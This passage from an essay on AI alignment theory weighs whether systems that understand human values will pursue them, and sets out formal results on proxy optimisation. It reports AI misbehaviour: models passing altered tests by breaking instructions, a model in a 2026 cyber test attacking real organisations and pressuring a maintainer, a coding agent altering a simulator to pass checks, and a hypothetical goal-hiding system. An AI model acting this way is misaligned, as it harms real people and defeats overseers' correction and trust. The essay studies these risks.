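Yudkowsky and Soares answered Barnett in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements well. He thinks the hard part is making a system pursue human values, because it can predict them without pursuing them. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but fails for other reasons.

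Soares pointed to an earlier paper whose abstract warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, made the same point with contraceptives. People know that natural selection "intended" sex to lead to children, but knowing this does not make them want to stop using contraception. Confidence tricksters are a more everyday example, as they are often very good at working out what their victims feel.

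One commenter in the discussion of Barnett's essay argued that it is harder to train a system to care than to know because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about economics too, so almost any training that rewards accuracy will tend to correct this. Such training need not correct bad preferences, because a system can have them and still be just as good at astrophysics.

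Another commenter objected that this depends on what developers choose to train for. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as mistakes about the world. The first commenter replied with the example of a system that developers train to want as many diamonds as possible. Suppose it comes to want digits of pi instead, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to get them, perhaps because it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. It would then make diamonds throughout its training, so training would not correct its goal. The objector answered that feedback becomes more detailed as training goes on, so a system that has learned not to lie can go on to learn the exceptions.

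The objector is right about any conduct that trainers can observe and grade. But finer feedback would help with the pi-lover only if some training example led it to behave differently from a system that really wanted diamonds. The thought experiment shows that a system like the pi-lover is possible, but not how often training would produce one.

Another comment in the thread states the difficulty more precisely. Let W be everything a system has learned about the world, and let K(g | W) be the number of bits needed to describe a goal g to someone who already knows W. Without W, a description of human values would be enormous. With W it could be short, because it only has to point to something the system already represents, which is why Barnett's objection has force. But a rich W also shortens the descriptions of other goals, including "whatever makes humans approve". The commenter argued that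 we should compare the lengths of these descriptions given W, since training may settle on the simplest goal that fits the examples.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that training favours simple goals in proportion to 2^(−K), and that both goals fit the examples equally well. The odds in favour of approval over values are then

2^(K(values | W) − K(approval | W)).

If it takes 30 bits to pick out human values and 20 to pick out approval, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the wrong goal is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more likely. These figures are invented, and real training does not follow so simple a rule. But they show how a system could understand human values so well that few bits are needed to pick them out, and still end up with a different goal.

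Soares worries more broadly that designers do not know how to aim a powerful system at anything at all. Soares's *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* gives the example of an AI that makes water. After reflecting on its values, the AI might conclude that it only ever liked heavy water, which contains deuterium, and make nothing else from then on. Its designers could have written "water" in clear English and had no reason to mention isotopes.

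Some people reject the distinction between predicting and wanting, at least for current models. One commenter asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them, and what observation would settle it. Another said that for GPT-4, "predicting" what a helpful assistant would write is practically the same as being helpful. People also disagree about how closely a model's knowledge is tied to its choices. A defender of MIRI's view joked that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody would think this solved much. The reply was that a language model is more like an adviser wired directly into one's brain, who follows every thought as it happens. Whether that is true of a given model depends on its inner workings, which researchers only partly understand.

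### Whether the reply keeps the first premise or replaces it

What the designers intend, the goal they write down, and what the trained system actually pursues can differ. The difficulties with "happy" and "alive" concern whether the written goal captures what the designers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about whether the trained system pursues the written goal. The argument for extinction requires only a gap between what the designers intend and what the system pursues, whichever step produces it.

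Maier and colleagues therefore treat training faults as a second source of mis-specification. They mention an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from photographs but failed when the insects appeared on unusual backgrounds, because it associated foliage with insects. If the training data count as part of the goal specification, the reply does preserve the first premise, that the goal will still be imperfect.

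However, the reason behind the premise has changed, and the new one is weaker in one respect. The old reason was that nobody can define happiness completely, whatever methods they use, which looked close to a matter of principle. The new reason is that training fails to give a system the values its developers describe. This is a claim about particular methods, and it could be true of today's methods but false of those used in ten years. Somebody who accepted the first premise because of ventilators and frozen bodies has so far seen no evidence for this claim about training.

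Barnett's historical complaint also has some merit. The essay quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which sounds like a worry about the first step. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. But Barnett never claimed that anyone had solved the problem of getting an AI to care about human values, so the two sides agree more than their tone suggests.

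Vojta Kovarik, who helped to write the four-premise argument, gave what is probably the best version of the reply in the same discussion. He accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but questioned whether powerful systems will care robustly. By this he meant that they do not also care about other things, that they generalise correctly (and don't, for example, just maximise human approval), and that their values survive much more optimisation. He said he would change his mind if there were models that users could not trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters on inputs and outputs. Kovarik therefore concedes everything Barnett observed. But his reply also turns the first premise into a prediction about systems that nobody has built, so evidence from existing systems can support it or count against it but cannot settle it.

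### What models know and what they do

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow the rules their own developers publish. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had a language model write 20 test prompts for each. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and language models judged whether each answer complied. For the main score, a developer's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers, on the grounds that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules in its own judgement. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

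Even the best of the three broke its developer's rules, as it understood them, nearly one time in five. Ahmed and colleagues chose the prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so this is not the failure rate in everyday use. The models are also old now.

One of the low scores arose because the judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. OpenAI's rules at the time asked a model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only disclaimers and generic advice, since improper advice could injure someone. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the narrow wording of the rule and missed its spirit. This is a problem for Barnett, who wanted to rely on models as judges of outcomes, because here they behaved rather like the literal-minded genie. But they were asked only whether an answer fitted a rule. If someone had asked them whether a person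 with no pulse should get CPR, they would surely have said yes.

*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026), examines more directly whether a model acts on an intention that it can plainly read. The researchers altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a program could pass only by violating the instructions. Leading models often passed. They probably understood the instructions, but a charitable explanation is that they took the tests to be the better guide to what the user wanted, as a human programmer might after finding that the two disagreed.

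The most worrying evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The test allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, although no harm resulted.

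Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the task it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

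This looks very much like the gap Yudkowsky described, since the model could make the right judgement but did not act on it. The model need not have wanted to harm anyone. People absorbed in a task also fail to apply things they know, or talk themselves into a convenient belief. But a system that recognises harm only when somebody asks is not much safer than one that cannot recognise it. Barnett could fairly reply that a separate question would have drawn the right answer from the model in these cases, and that designers could ask it before letting a system act. The check would then be a restriction on the system and no longer part of its goal, so the first premise would stand and the argument would depend more on the fourth.

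### Natural concepts and extreme cases

A more ambitious reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth. According to this hypothesis, good learners will converge on much the same concepts because the structure of the world makes some ways of summarising it far more useful than others. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but predicting how hard it will push on a piston takes little more than its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas. Physicists on another planet would presumably arrive at the concept of temperature too. If "person" and "happiness" are natural in the same way, a machine might learn them exactly as we have them, and the structure of the world would fill the gaps its training examples leave.

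The hypothesis depends on learners having limited resources. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay imagined a machine with unlimited computing power that predicts events by simulating the whole universe at the level of basic physics. Such a machine would not need a concept of temperature, let alone happiness. Real machines have finite computing power, so the example restricts the hypothesis but does not refute it.

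Language models are weaker evidence than they seem that machines would arrive at human concepts by themselves, because they learned their concepts from human writing. Image classifiers, which learn from pixels and labels, label ordinary photographs much as people do, but static that a person would hardly notice can make one label a gorilla as a school bus. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that such mistakes often come from patterns that help predict the correct label but that people never use. Two good learners can therefore rely on different real patterns and label the same image differently.

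The concepts that matter most for safety may be uncommon. Yudkowsky argued in the thread that designers should want a powerful system to value accepting correction and having little impact on the world, among other things. He said these values are missing from the training text because they play no part in everyday human life. Someone replied that people write about them all the time. Both could be right, because a model may learn the phrases well from text that contains very few examples of anyone living by them.

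Even a natural concept has a range in which it works. It makes little sense to ask for the temperature of three molecules, and "alive" was a good concept until ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had died. A system that optimises hard will search outside that range. Suppose a model scores plans by its concept of happiness, and one plan in a million wouldn't make people happy but scores higher than any plan that would. If a system draws ten plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it draws such a plan, and therefore picks it, is about one in 100,000. If it draws ten million, the chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99 percent, even though the concept is just as accurate as before.

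Much therefore depends on how a system uses the concept it has learned. An image generator asked for the most cat-like picture possible will produce a cat. But if a program searches all possible images for the one that a simple classifier rates most cat-like, it may find a pattern that no one would recognise as a cat. Current language models mostly work like the image generator, which is one reason they seldom carry an instruction to a destructive extreme. Extreme optimisation works like the search, and experiments on learned reward models have shown that a score can keep rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall.

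Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgement is hard to apply here, because ordinary people don't agree about simulated minds and most have never considered them. Barnett asked Soares whether humans in general cannot identify what is worth optimising for, or whether only extraordinary ones can. Soares answered that sufficiently careful humans can if they are allowed to be indirect and need not hand over the result in a form that a superintelligent optimiser could use. As a test, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. If the model worked out for itself that naming the right goal directly is too hard, and suggested an indirect method instead, Soares would count that as at least some evidence of the relevant ability.

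## What happens to the values a goal leaves out

Suppose a system's goal covers most of what people care about but omits music. Music takes time, money and materials, so a system that can use these for its own goal will achieve more of that goal by taking them, even though it has no reason to oppose music itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled this process mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and worked out when it leaves people worse off.

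### A list of features and a budget

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that people value, such as health or friendship. True utility U and a cost function C both rise with every feature. A state s is feasible if it is within budget, written C(s) ≤ 0, and no feature is below its floor, the lowest value it can take.

The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the features, with J smaller than L. Designers leave features out because they make mistakes, some features are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive, as with the contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. The system then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about how it gets there, so their results do not depend on the method of optimisation.

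Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This limit represents the users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

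Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. The system raises revenue and engagement equally. Once the budget runs out, it lowers diversity and well-being equally to free up resources for further increases.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
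| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system uses up spare budget, and true utility rises with the proxy. After the halfway point true utility falls as the proxy keeps rising, and the whole gain is gone by the time the proxy reaches 14. The final step raises the proxy by only one percent but lowers true utility by nearly two units. Much of the damage therefore comes from pushing the proxy to its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four features as the proxy, and in each case true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

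### Why omitted features fall to the floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. They prove this by contradiction, first assuming that some omitted feature k is above its lowest possible value in the final state.

1. Lower k by a small amount ε. The proxy does not depend on k, so the score stays the same.
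2. Cost rises with every feature, so lowering k frees some of the budget.
3. Spend what this frees on a feature j that the proxy does include, raising it by δ. Because the cost function is continuous, some small enough δ will fit the budget.
4. The proxy rises with j, so the new state scores higher than the supposedly final one.

The system had therefore not finished, which contradicts the assumption. The same trade stays available until k reaches its floor.

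This proof does not use true utility, so the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), extends its result to proxies that are correlated with what people care about but include none of it. Suppose someone cares about health but maximises their daily step count, because healthy people tend to walk more. If health and steps compete for the same resources, maximising steps will reduce health to its minimum, and the correlation that made step count a sensible measure will disappear.

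Anyone who wanted the highest step count would still look after their health at least well enough to keep walking, though. The model rules this out by assuming that cost rises with every feature, so lowering health always leaves more room for steps. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that assumptions of this kind were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader could miss it. The complaint is fair, because the theorem applies to values that compete with the proxy however far they have already been reduced. If an omitted value also helps to produce what the proxy measures, a system has a reason to preserve as much of it as is useful.

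It isn't always bad for a feature to be at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives a case in which two features, x and y, share a budget of 5, so x + y ≤ 5. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. If neither feature can go below zero, the system spends everything on y and gets a true utility of 10, the highest possible. Similarly, a charity can do more good by scrapping the less effective of its two programmes and spending the money on the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns that results about proxies don't show that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

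### When the loss has no limit

A second theorem gives a condition under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for every number u, the states that are within budget and worth at least u form a compact set, ignoring the floors. A set of states is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. This means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach states that are either over budget or bad.

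If the compactness condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any omitted feature k and any level u, there is a floor for k low enough that full optimisation ends with true utility no higher than u. The converse also holds, so compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

The argument resembles the earlier proof. Consider the set of states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Lowering k slightly from that state frees resources to increase a feature in the proxy. The new state scores higher than any in the set, so it must be worth less than u. The system will therefore leave the set, provided that k's floor is low enough to allow the trade.

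Compactness usually holds because of diminishing returns. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper lists sufficient conditions: each extra unit of a feature adds less value than the one before, and eventually almost none; each unit takes at least some fixed amount of resources; and neither the value of a feature nor the resources it takes depend on the levels of the others. Under these conditions, the system keeps adding to things that people already have in plenty by taking away things that they have almost run out of. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, connects this with Omohundro's argument about resources, since the system takes the resources that sustained a neglected value and uses them elsewhere.

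One NeurIPS referee thought the theorem was close to a truism. In the referee's paraphrase, moving arbitrarily far can fail to lower utility arbitrarily only if it is possible to move arbitrarily far without lowering utility arbitrarily. Much of the mathematics does amount to this. But another referee welcomed the theorem for turning Russell's informal remark about unconstrained variables into a result with stated conditions, which people can now argue about.

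### Happiness and beauty

Neth does this with an example small enough to work by hand. The world has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and together they must satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the amount of the budget that feature uses, so pushing a feature to an extreme uses up the budget quickly. The best state has x = y by symmetry, which gives 2^x = 10 and x ≈ 3.32. This state is worth about 6.64.

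Now suppose that nobody can measure beauty, and a system maximises x alone. It lowers y to its floor of 0, where 2^y = 1, and uses the other 19 units for happiness, so x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25. The resulting state is worth 4.25, which is a good deal worse than a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, but slightly better than one of (2, 2), worth 4.

Compactness holds in this example, yet the world that started at (2, 2) gains from losing its beauty. Neth's first criticism is that the theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. The table shows how the result changes with the lowest level that beauty can reach.

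| Floor for beauty | Happiness at the proxy's best state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so nearly all the extra sacrifice is wasted. The system makes it anyway because any gain in x counts, however tiny, and a loss in y does not. The harm depends almost entirely on how far y can fall. A real feature may have a floor that people could live with, or one that is finite but still disastrous. The number of living people, for example, cannot fall below zero, but zero would mean extinction.

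Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true utility function that is bounded below, that is, one with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose no state is worth less than m. Then the set of states worth at least m includes every feasible state. This set is unbounded, because a state stays feasible however far its features fall, so it is not compact and the theorem does not apply.

This is awkward because a limit on how bad things can get should not make proxies safe. Neth replaces x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states as the old function did. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to the corner, but compactness fails. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on the numbers assigned to the states, even when people's preferences between the states are the same. Some philosophers also reject unbounded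 utility functions because they cause problems for choices under uncertainty.

### Balance instead of compactness

Neth accepts the result that features left out of the goal fall to their minimum values, and gives two conditions that provide a better reason to think this is bad.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy puts all omitted features at their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach a best state. In the example, the best state has beauty at 3.32, above its floor, so the condition holds and the proxy's optimum has lower true utility.

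*Actual Balance* compares outcomes with the status quo. It holds if some omitted feature k is above its floor today and every feasible state with k at its floor is worse than today's. Full optimisation puts k at its floor, so it makes the world worse whenever the condition holds. A world at (3, 3) meets the condition, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. A world at (2, 2) rightly fails it, because full optimisation improves that world.

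Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. The present state is better than every state in which k is at its minimum, and the best feasible state is at least as good as the present one, so k must be above its minimum in the best feasible state.

Actual Balance and Minimal Balance assume less than compactness does about how far value can be put into numbers. Compactness is sure to still hold after a change of unit and zero point, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it may not hold after other rescalings. Actual Balance still holds after any rescaling that keeps the states in the same order, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Someone who doubts that true utility is a precise quantity can therefore still accept either condition.

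Neth argues heuristically for Minimal Balance by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a sensible settlement would not leave all the absent parties with nothing. This is not very convincing, because beauty has no claim to fair treatment, and in the charity example the best division gives one programme nothing. The case for Actual Balance is stronger. Neth describes a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them. But if every paper became as insignificant as a paper can be, no number of them would make the department better at research than it is now.

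One could complain that Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is meant to prove, because the theorem already guarantees that k goes to its floor and the condition adds that this would be worse than today. But the condition breaks a vague worry into claims that people can check one feature at a time. For example, if a goal omits breathable air, whose floor is no air at all, Actual Balance requires every possible airless world to be worse than the present one. Most people would agree at once, though someone who thinks simulated people could flourish without air would not.

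Neth also calculates how much true utility people lose by maximising a proxy. In the example, maximising happiness alone yields about 2.40 units less than the best state. If discovering and maximising true utility would itself use up 3 units, people would do better to use the faulty proxy. Compared with the status quo, using the proxy loses 1.75 units if the world starts at (3, 3) but gains 0.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

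All these results are about where optimisation ends. Neth acknowledges that any conclusion about how quickly the world gets there requires further assumptions about the route. True utility might rise for a long time first, as in the website example, or fall from the start. The results also apply only to a single fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under strong assumptions, updating the proxy or holding the omitted features constant can avoid the loss.

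### Nothing left out, but the wrong weights

Even a designer who lists everything people value can get the goal wrong. Cross and colleagues studied a system whose training guarantees that it values every feature people value and always prefers more of each. It can still differ from people in how much of one feature it will give up for another. They call its goal a tradeoff proxy.

Such a system always ends on the frontier, the set of feasible states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. Anywhere else, it could score higher by raising one feature without lowering any other. This guarantees that the system wastes nothing, but the frontier may include some very poor states. Cross and colleagues proved that for any state on the frontier, however poor, there is a tradeoff proxy that ranks it above all other feasible states.

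In their theorem, a proxy is η-catastrophic if, as optimisation power grows without limit, expected true utility ends up at or below a threshold η (eta), whatever the starting point and the method. If the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has true utility of η or less.

They illustrate the theorem with a restaurant. An AI agent buys the ingredients and cooks, and it values both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Better ingredients cost more, so the budget can cover a few excellent meals or many poor ones. The owner would like a compromise, but some goals that rise with both quantities are best satisfied by serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction completely. The agent would then ruin the restaurant even though its goal included everything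 the owner values.

The harm done by the wrong weights depends on which combinations of features are possible. Suppose people value 2a + b, the system maximises a + 2b, and neither a nor b can go below zero.

- If a and b share a budget of 10, so a + b ≤ 10, people would put everything into a and get 20. The system puts everything into b, which is worth 10 to them, so half the value is lost.
- If the squares share a budget of 100, so a² + b² ≤ 100, extremes are expensive. The best state is worth 22.4 to people and the system's choice 17.9, a loss of a fifth.
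- If the two do not compete and each can reach 10 by itself, the system and the people both choose (10, 10) and nothing is lost.

In Neth's example of a world with happiness and beauty, giving beauty a moderately wrong weight loses little value, but giving it a very low weight has the same effect as leaving it out. The system maximises x + wy, where x is happiness, y is beauty and the correct weight w is 1. With a weight of one half, it reaches a state worth 6.47, less than three percent below the best. A weight of a quarter gives 6.00, and a tenth gives 5.05. At any weight below 1/19, the system reduces beauty to its minimum and reaches a state worth 4.25, the same state it would reach if its goal omitted beauty.

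The worst imaginable outcome is harder to reach with a tradeoff proxy. Cross and colleagues show that it can happen only if the feasible set has a state that is neither better on every count nor worse on every count than any other feasible state. A diamond-shaped set has such corners, but they describe this as "not terribly natural". In Neth's world the worst state is (0, 0), and no tradeoff proxy leads there, because happiness and beauty could both still rise. Every state on the frontier is worth at least 4.25.

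Cross and colleagues also stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist. They do not estimate how often training would produce one, which would require knowing something about which goals training favours. Their other two models, which involve a different kind of error, are relevant to how small a mistake can be and still be disastrous.

### Lost value and extinction

None of these models explicitly represents death. They describe a state as a list of numbers, and the lowest level of well-being could stand for a world where everyone is dead, a world where everyone is alive but miserable, or a website full of clickbait. One referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences at all, and also objected that the model assumes a system able to do almost anything, while engineers build AI for narrow tasks. Language models that take on many kinds of work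 have since weakened the second objection, but the first remains.

Kovarik and colleagues hold that a model can test the argument for extinction only if some of its outcomes represent human extinction. They would also object to a model that includes well-being as a predefined variable, because it skips the difficulty of defining well-being, just as a model with actions labelled "help" and "harm" does.

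The model could easily be made to produce extinction, but this would prove very little. If one feature is the number of living humans, with a floor of zero, and the proxy leaves it out, extinction follows from the theorem about omitted features. But the cost function would already assume that each living person takes up resources the system could use for its goal, and that people contribute nothing to that goal. Those assumptions are close to the second and third premises of the argument for extinction, so the model cannot be evidence for them. At present they are false of most goals, since people grow the food, run the power stations and build the machines. The argument works only if they become true of a sufficiently powerful system.

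Mentioning people in the goal would also not be enough to protect what makes their lives good. If the proxy counts living humans but omits their happiness, and the two compete for resources, the theorem implies that happiness falls to its minimum but allows a very large population. Almost everything of value could then be lost without human extinction. If the goal includes people but gives them too little weight, their number could still fall to zero, as beauty does in Neth's world at any weight below 1/19.

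## How small an error is dangerous, and how much optimisation it takes

A goal can include everything people value, with the right weights, and still be wrong about one state of the world. Cross and colleagues proved that a single mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible state if the system optimises hard enough.

### One wrong state

In the finite model, the world has N possible states, and people score each of them from 0 to 1. Training guarantees only that the system's scores differ from people's on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose people give no state a 1. A goal that leads to the worst state can then satisfy this guarantee whenever β is at least 1/N, which means whenever an error on even one state is allowed. One such goal matches the human scores on every state except the worst, which it scores 1.

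Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction. A system controls two switches, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Human score | System's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system's goal is wrong about one state in four. How much harm this does depends on the optimisation power, k. One simple way to model this is to start with equal probabilities for all the states, multiply each probability by e^(k × the system's score for that state), and rescale so that they add up to 1. The expected human score is 0.50 at k = 0 and 0.49 at k = 1, but it drops to 0.26 at k = 10 and to 0.006 at k = 50.

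A junction with 20 switches has 2²⁰ settings, or 1,048,576, so a goal that is wrong about one setting has an error rate of about one in a million. If the system scores every other setting at 0.9 or less, it has a more than even chance of choosing the bad one once e^(0.1k) exceeds N − 1, where k is the optimisation power and N is the number of settings. That happens by k = 11 with two switches and by k = 139 with twenty, so the power needed grows only about 13 times while the number of settings grows about 260,000 times.

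People who would be happy with many different outcomes are better protected. If they consider P of the states perfect, and their scores take at least three different values, a catastrophic goal must score all P of them wrongly, as well as the worst state. With 100,000 perfect settings out of the million or so, that requires an error rate of about 9.5 percent. However, Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic only if every possible optimiser would end up in the worst state. A goal that scores both the perfect settings and the crash at 1 does not qualify, but a system with that goal would have no reason to avoid the crash.

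### A thin spike

Real states of the world do not come as a list, so the continuous model describes each state with n numbers between 0 and 1, which could be the positions of atoms in a box. Scores vary smoothly with these numbers. Testers sample states at random and accept a goal if the probability that its score differs from the human score by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic goal can pass this test for any α and β above zero. The goal follows the human scores almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state, where its score rises to 1, higher than at any other state.

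In a world with many dimensions, a spike can be fairly wide and still take up almost no room. A region that covers a tenth of the range in each of 6 dimensions fills a millionth of the whole. In 30 dimensions it fills only 10⁻³⁰ of the whole, and random sampling would practically never find it. The testers could rule out the very worst outcome by always checking the worst state, but they would need to know beforehand which state that is, and goals leading to states almost as bad could still pass.

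The amount of optimisation needed to do harm depends a good deal on how the system searches. Like the testers, a system that searched at random would need something like 10³⁰ attempts to find the spike, but one that could work out from its own goal where the high scores are might go almost straight there.

### Whether training would produce such a goal

Like the result about tradeoff proxies, these theorems prove only that catastrophic goals exist, and Cross and colleagues describe the goal with the spike as "not particularly natural". Estimating how likely training is to produce a catastrophic goal would require a prior, meaning a probability for each goal that training might produce.

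The simplest prior treats all goals that fit the training data as equally likely. Maier and colleagues note that vastly more predictors fit a finite set of examples than give the best answer everywhere. They conclude that some inputs will still cause errors as models and datasets grow, which is a modest claim and probably true. Someone might go further and argue that training will probably produce a bad goal because most of the goals that fit are bad. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same counting would also prove that neural networks cannot generalise, because most functions that fit the training data give nonsense on anything new. Networks do generalise, so training does not choose evenly among the functions that fit, and showing that a bad goal is likely would take more than counting.

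Some evidence suggests that training favours simple functions, so a natural alternative is the earlier rule that each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight. In the 20-switch junction, a goal might match human scores except for one setting, which it scores as 1. Describing such a goal takes 20 extra bits to name the setting and a further c bits to state that there is an exception, so each one is 2^(20+c) times less likely than the correct goal. But there are about 2²⁰ such goals, so together they are only 2^c times less likely. Their combined weight is a quarter of the correct goal's if c is 2, and about a billionth if c is 30.

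The value of c depends on the language used to write the descriptions. Cross and colleagues point out that choosing a suitable universal Turing machine, the formal counterpart of such a language, can make the probability of any given goal arbitrarily large or small. A useful answer requires knowing which language a real training process resembles, which nobody has worked out.

Some dangerous errors are much more natural than a spike. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which a designer slightly confuses means with ends. In a numerical version, a system waits in an ordinary state worth 0 until, after a thousand steps on average, it can move to an unpleasant state worth −1. From there it can reach a goal worth 100, which sends it back to the start. Repeating this trip earns about 0.1 per step, the best possible average. If the designer scores the unpleasant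 state at 5 because it leads somewhere good, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while repeating the trip still earns only about 0.1. The system therefore stays there for ever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

People make this mistake easily, because they prefer clips of a game in which the player is getting closer to the treasure. Van Roy mentions a system trained on such choices to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. But the damage depends on a special situation, in which the real goal is slow to reach and the system can linger at the stage before it.

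### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human values a goal must contain to be safe. They consider only consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than the acts that produce them. The designer fixes the goal first. The system then learns how its environment works and acts to achieve the highest-scoring outcome.

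One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a goal based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the limits on the sensors and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would be fairly safe, because even getting a code change accepted takes some skill.

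Their main theorem needs a few quantities:

- The threshold v is the average true utility below which they call the result catastrophic.
- The baseline b describes what happens when a capable system optimises a goal that contains no information about human values. It is the average true utility of the result plus half its standard deviation, for the best such goal.
- The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that knew its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let p be the largest attainability of any outcome.

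If the system's average true utility is at least v, then the information that its goal carries about true utility is at least

(1/p) × D(v‖b), where D(v‖b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it grows as the baseline gets worse.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, and the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer has to write the goal before learning which. The system will pick the outcome in that group that its goal ranks highest. To get an acceptable result half the time, the designer needs a goal whose top-ranked outcome is acceptable in about half of the groups. Raising that share from one in a hundred to one in two takes at least D(0.5‖0.01),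 or 2.33 bits, per group. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is at least 2.33 million bits.

That is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel, and a designer could supply it without much trouble. So an attainability of one in a million does not by itself make a safe goal impractical.

If the threshold and the attainability stay the same but acceptable outcomes are so rare that naming one takes a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, D is close to half that number and the total is 4 × 10¹⁸ bits, or half a million terabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 1.1 × 10¹² bits, so storing the goal would take more than three million such models.

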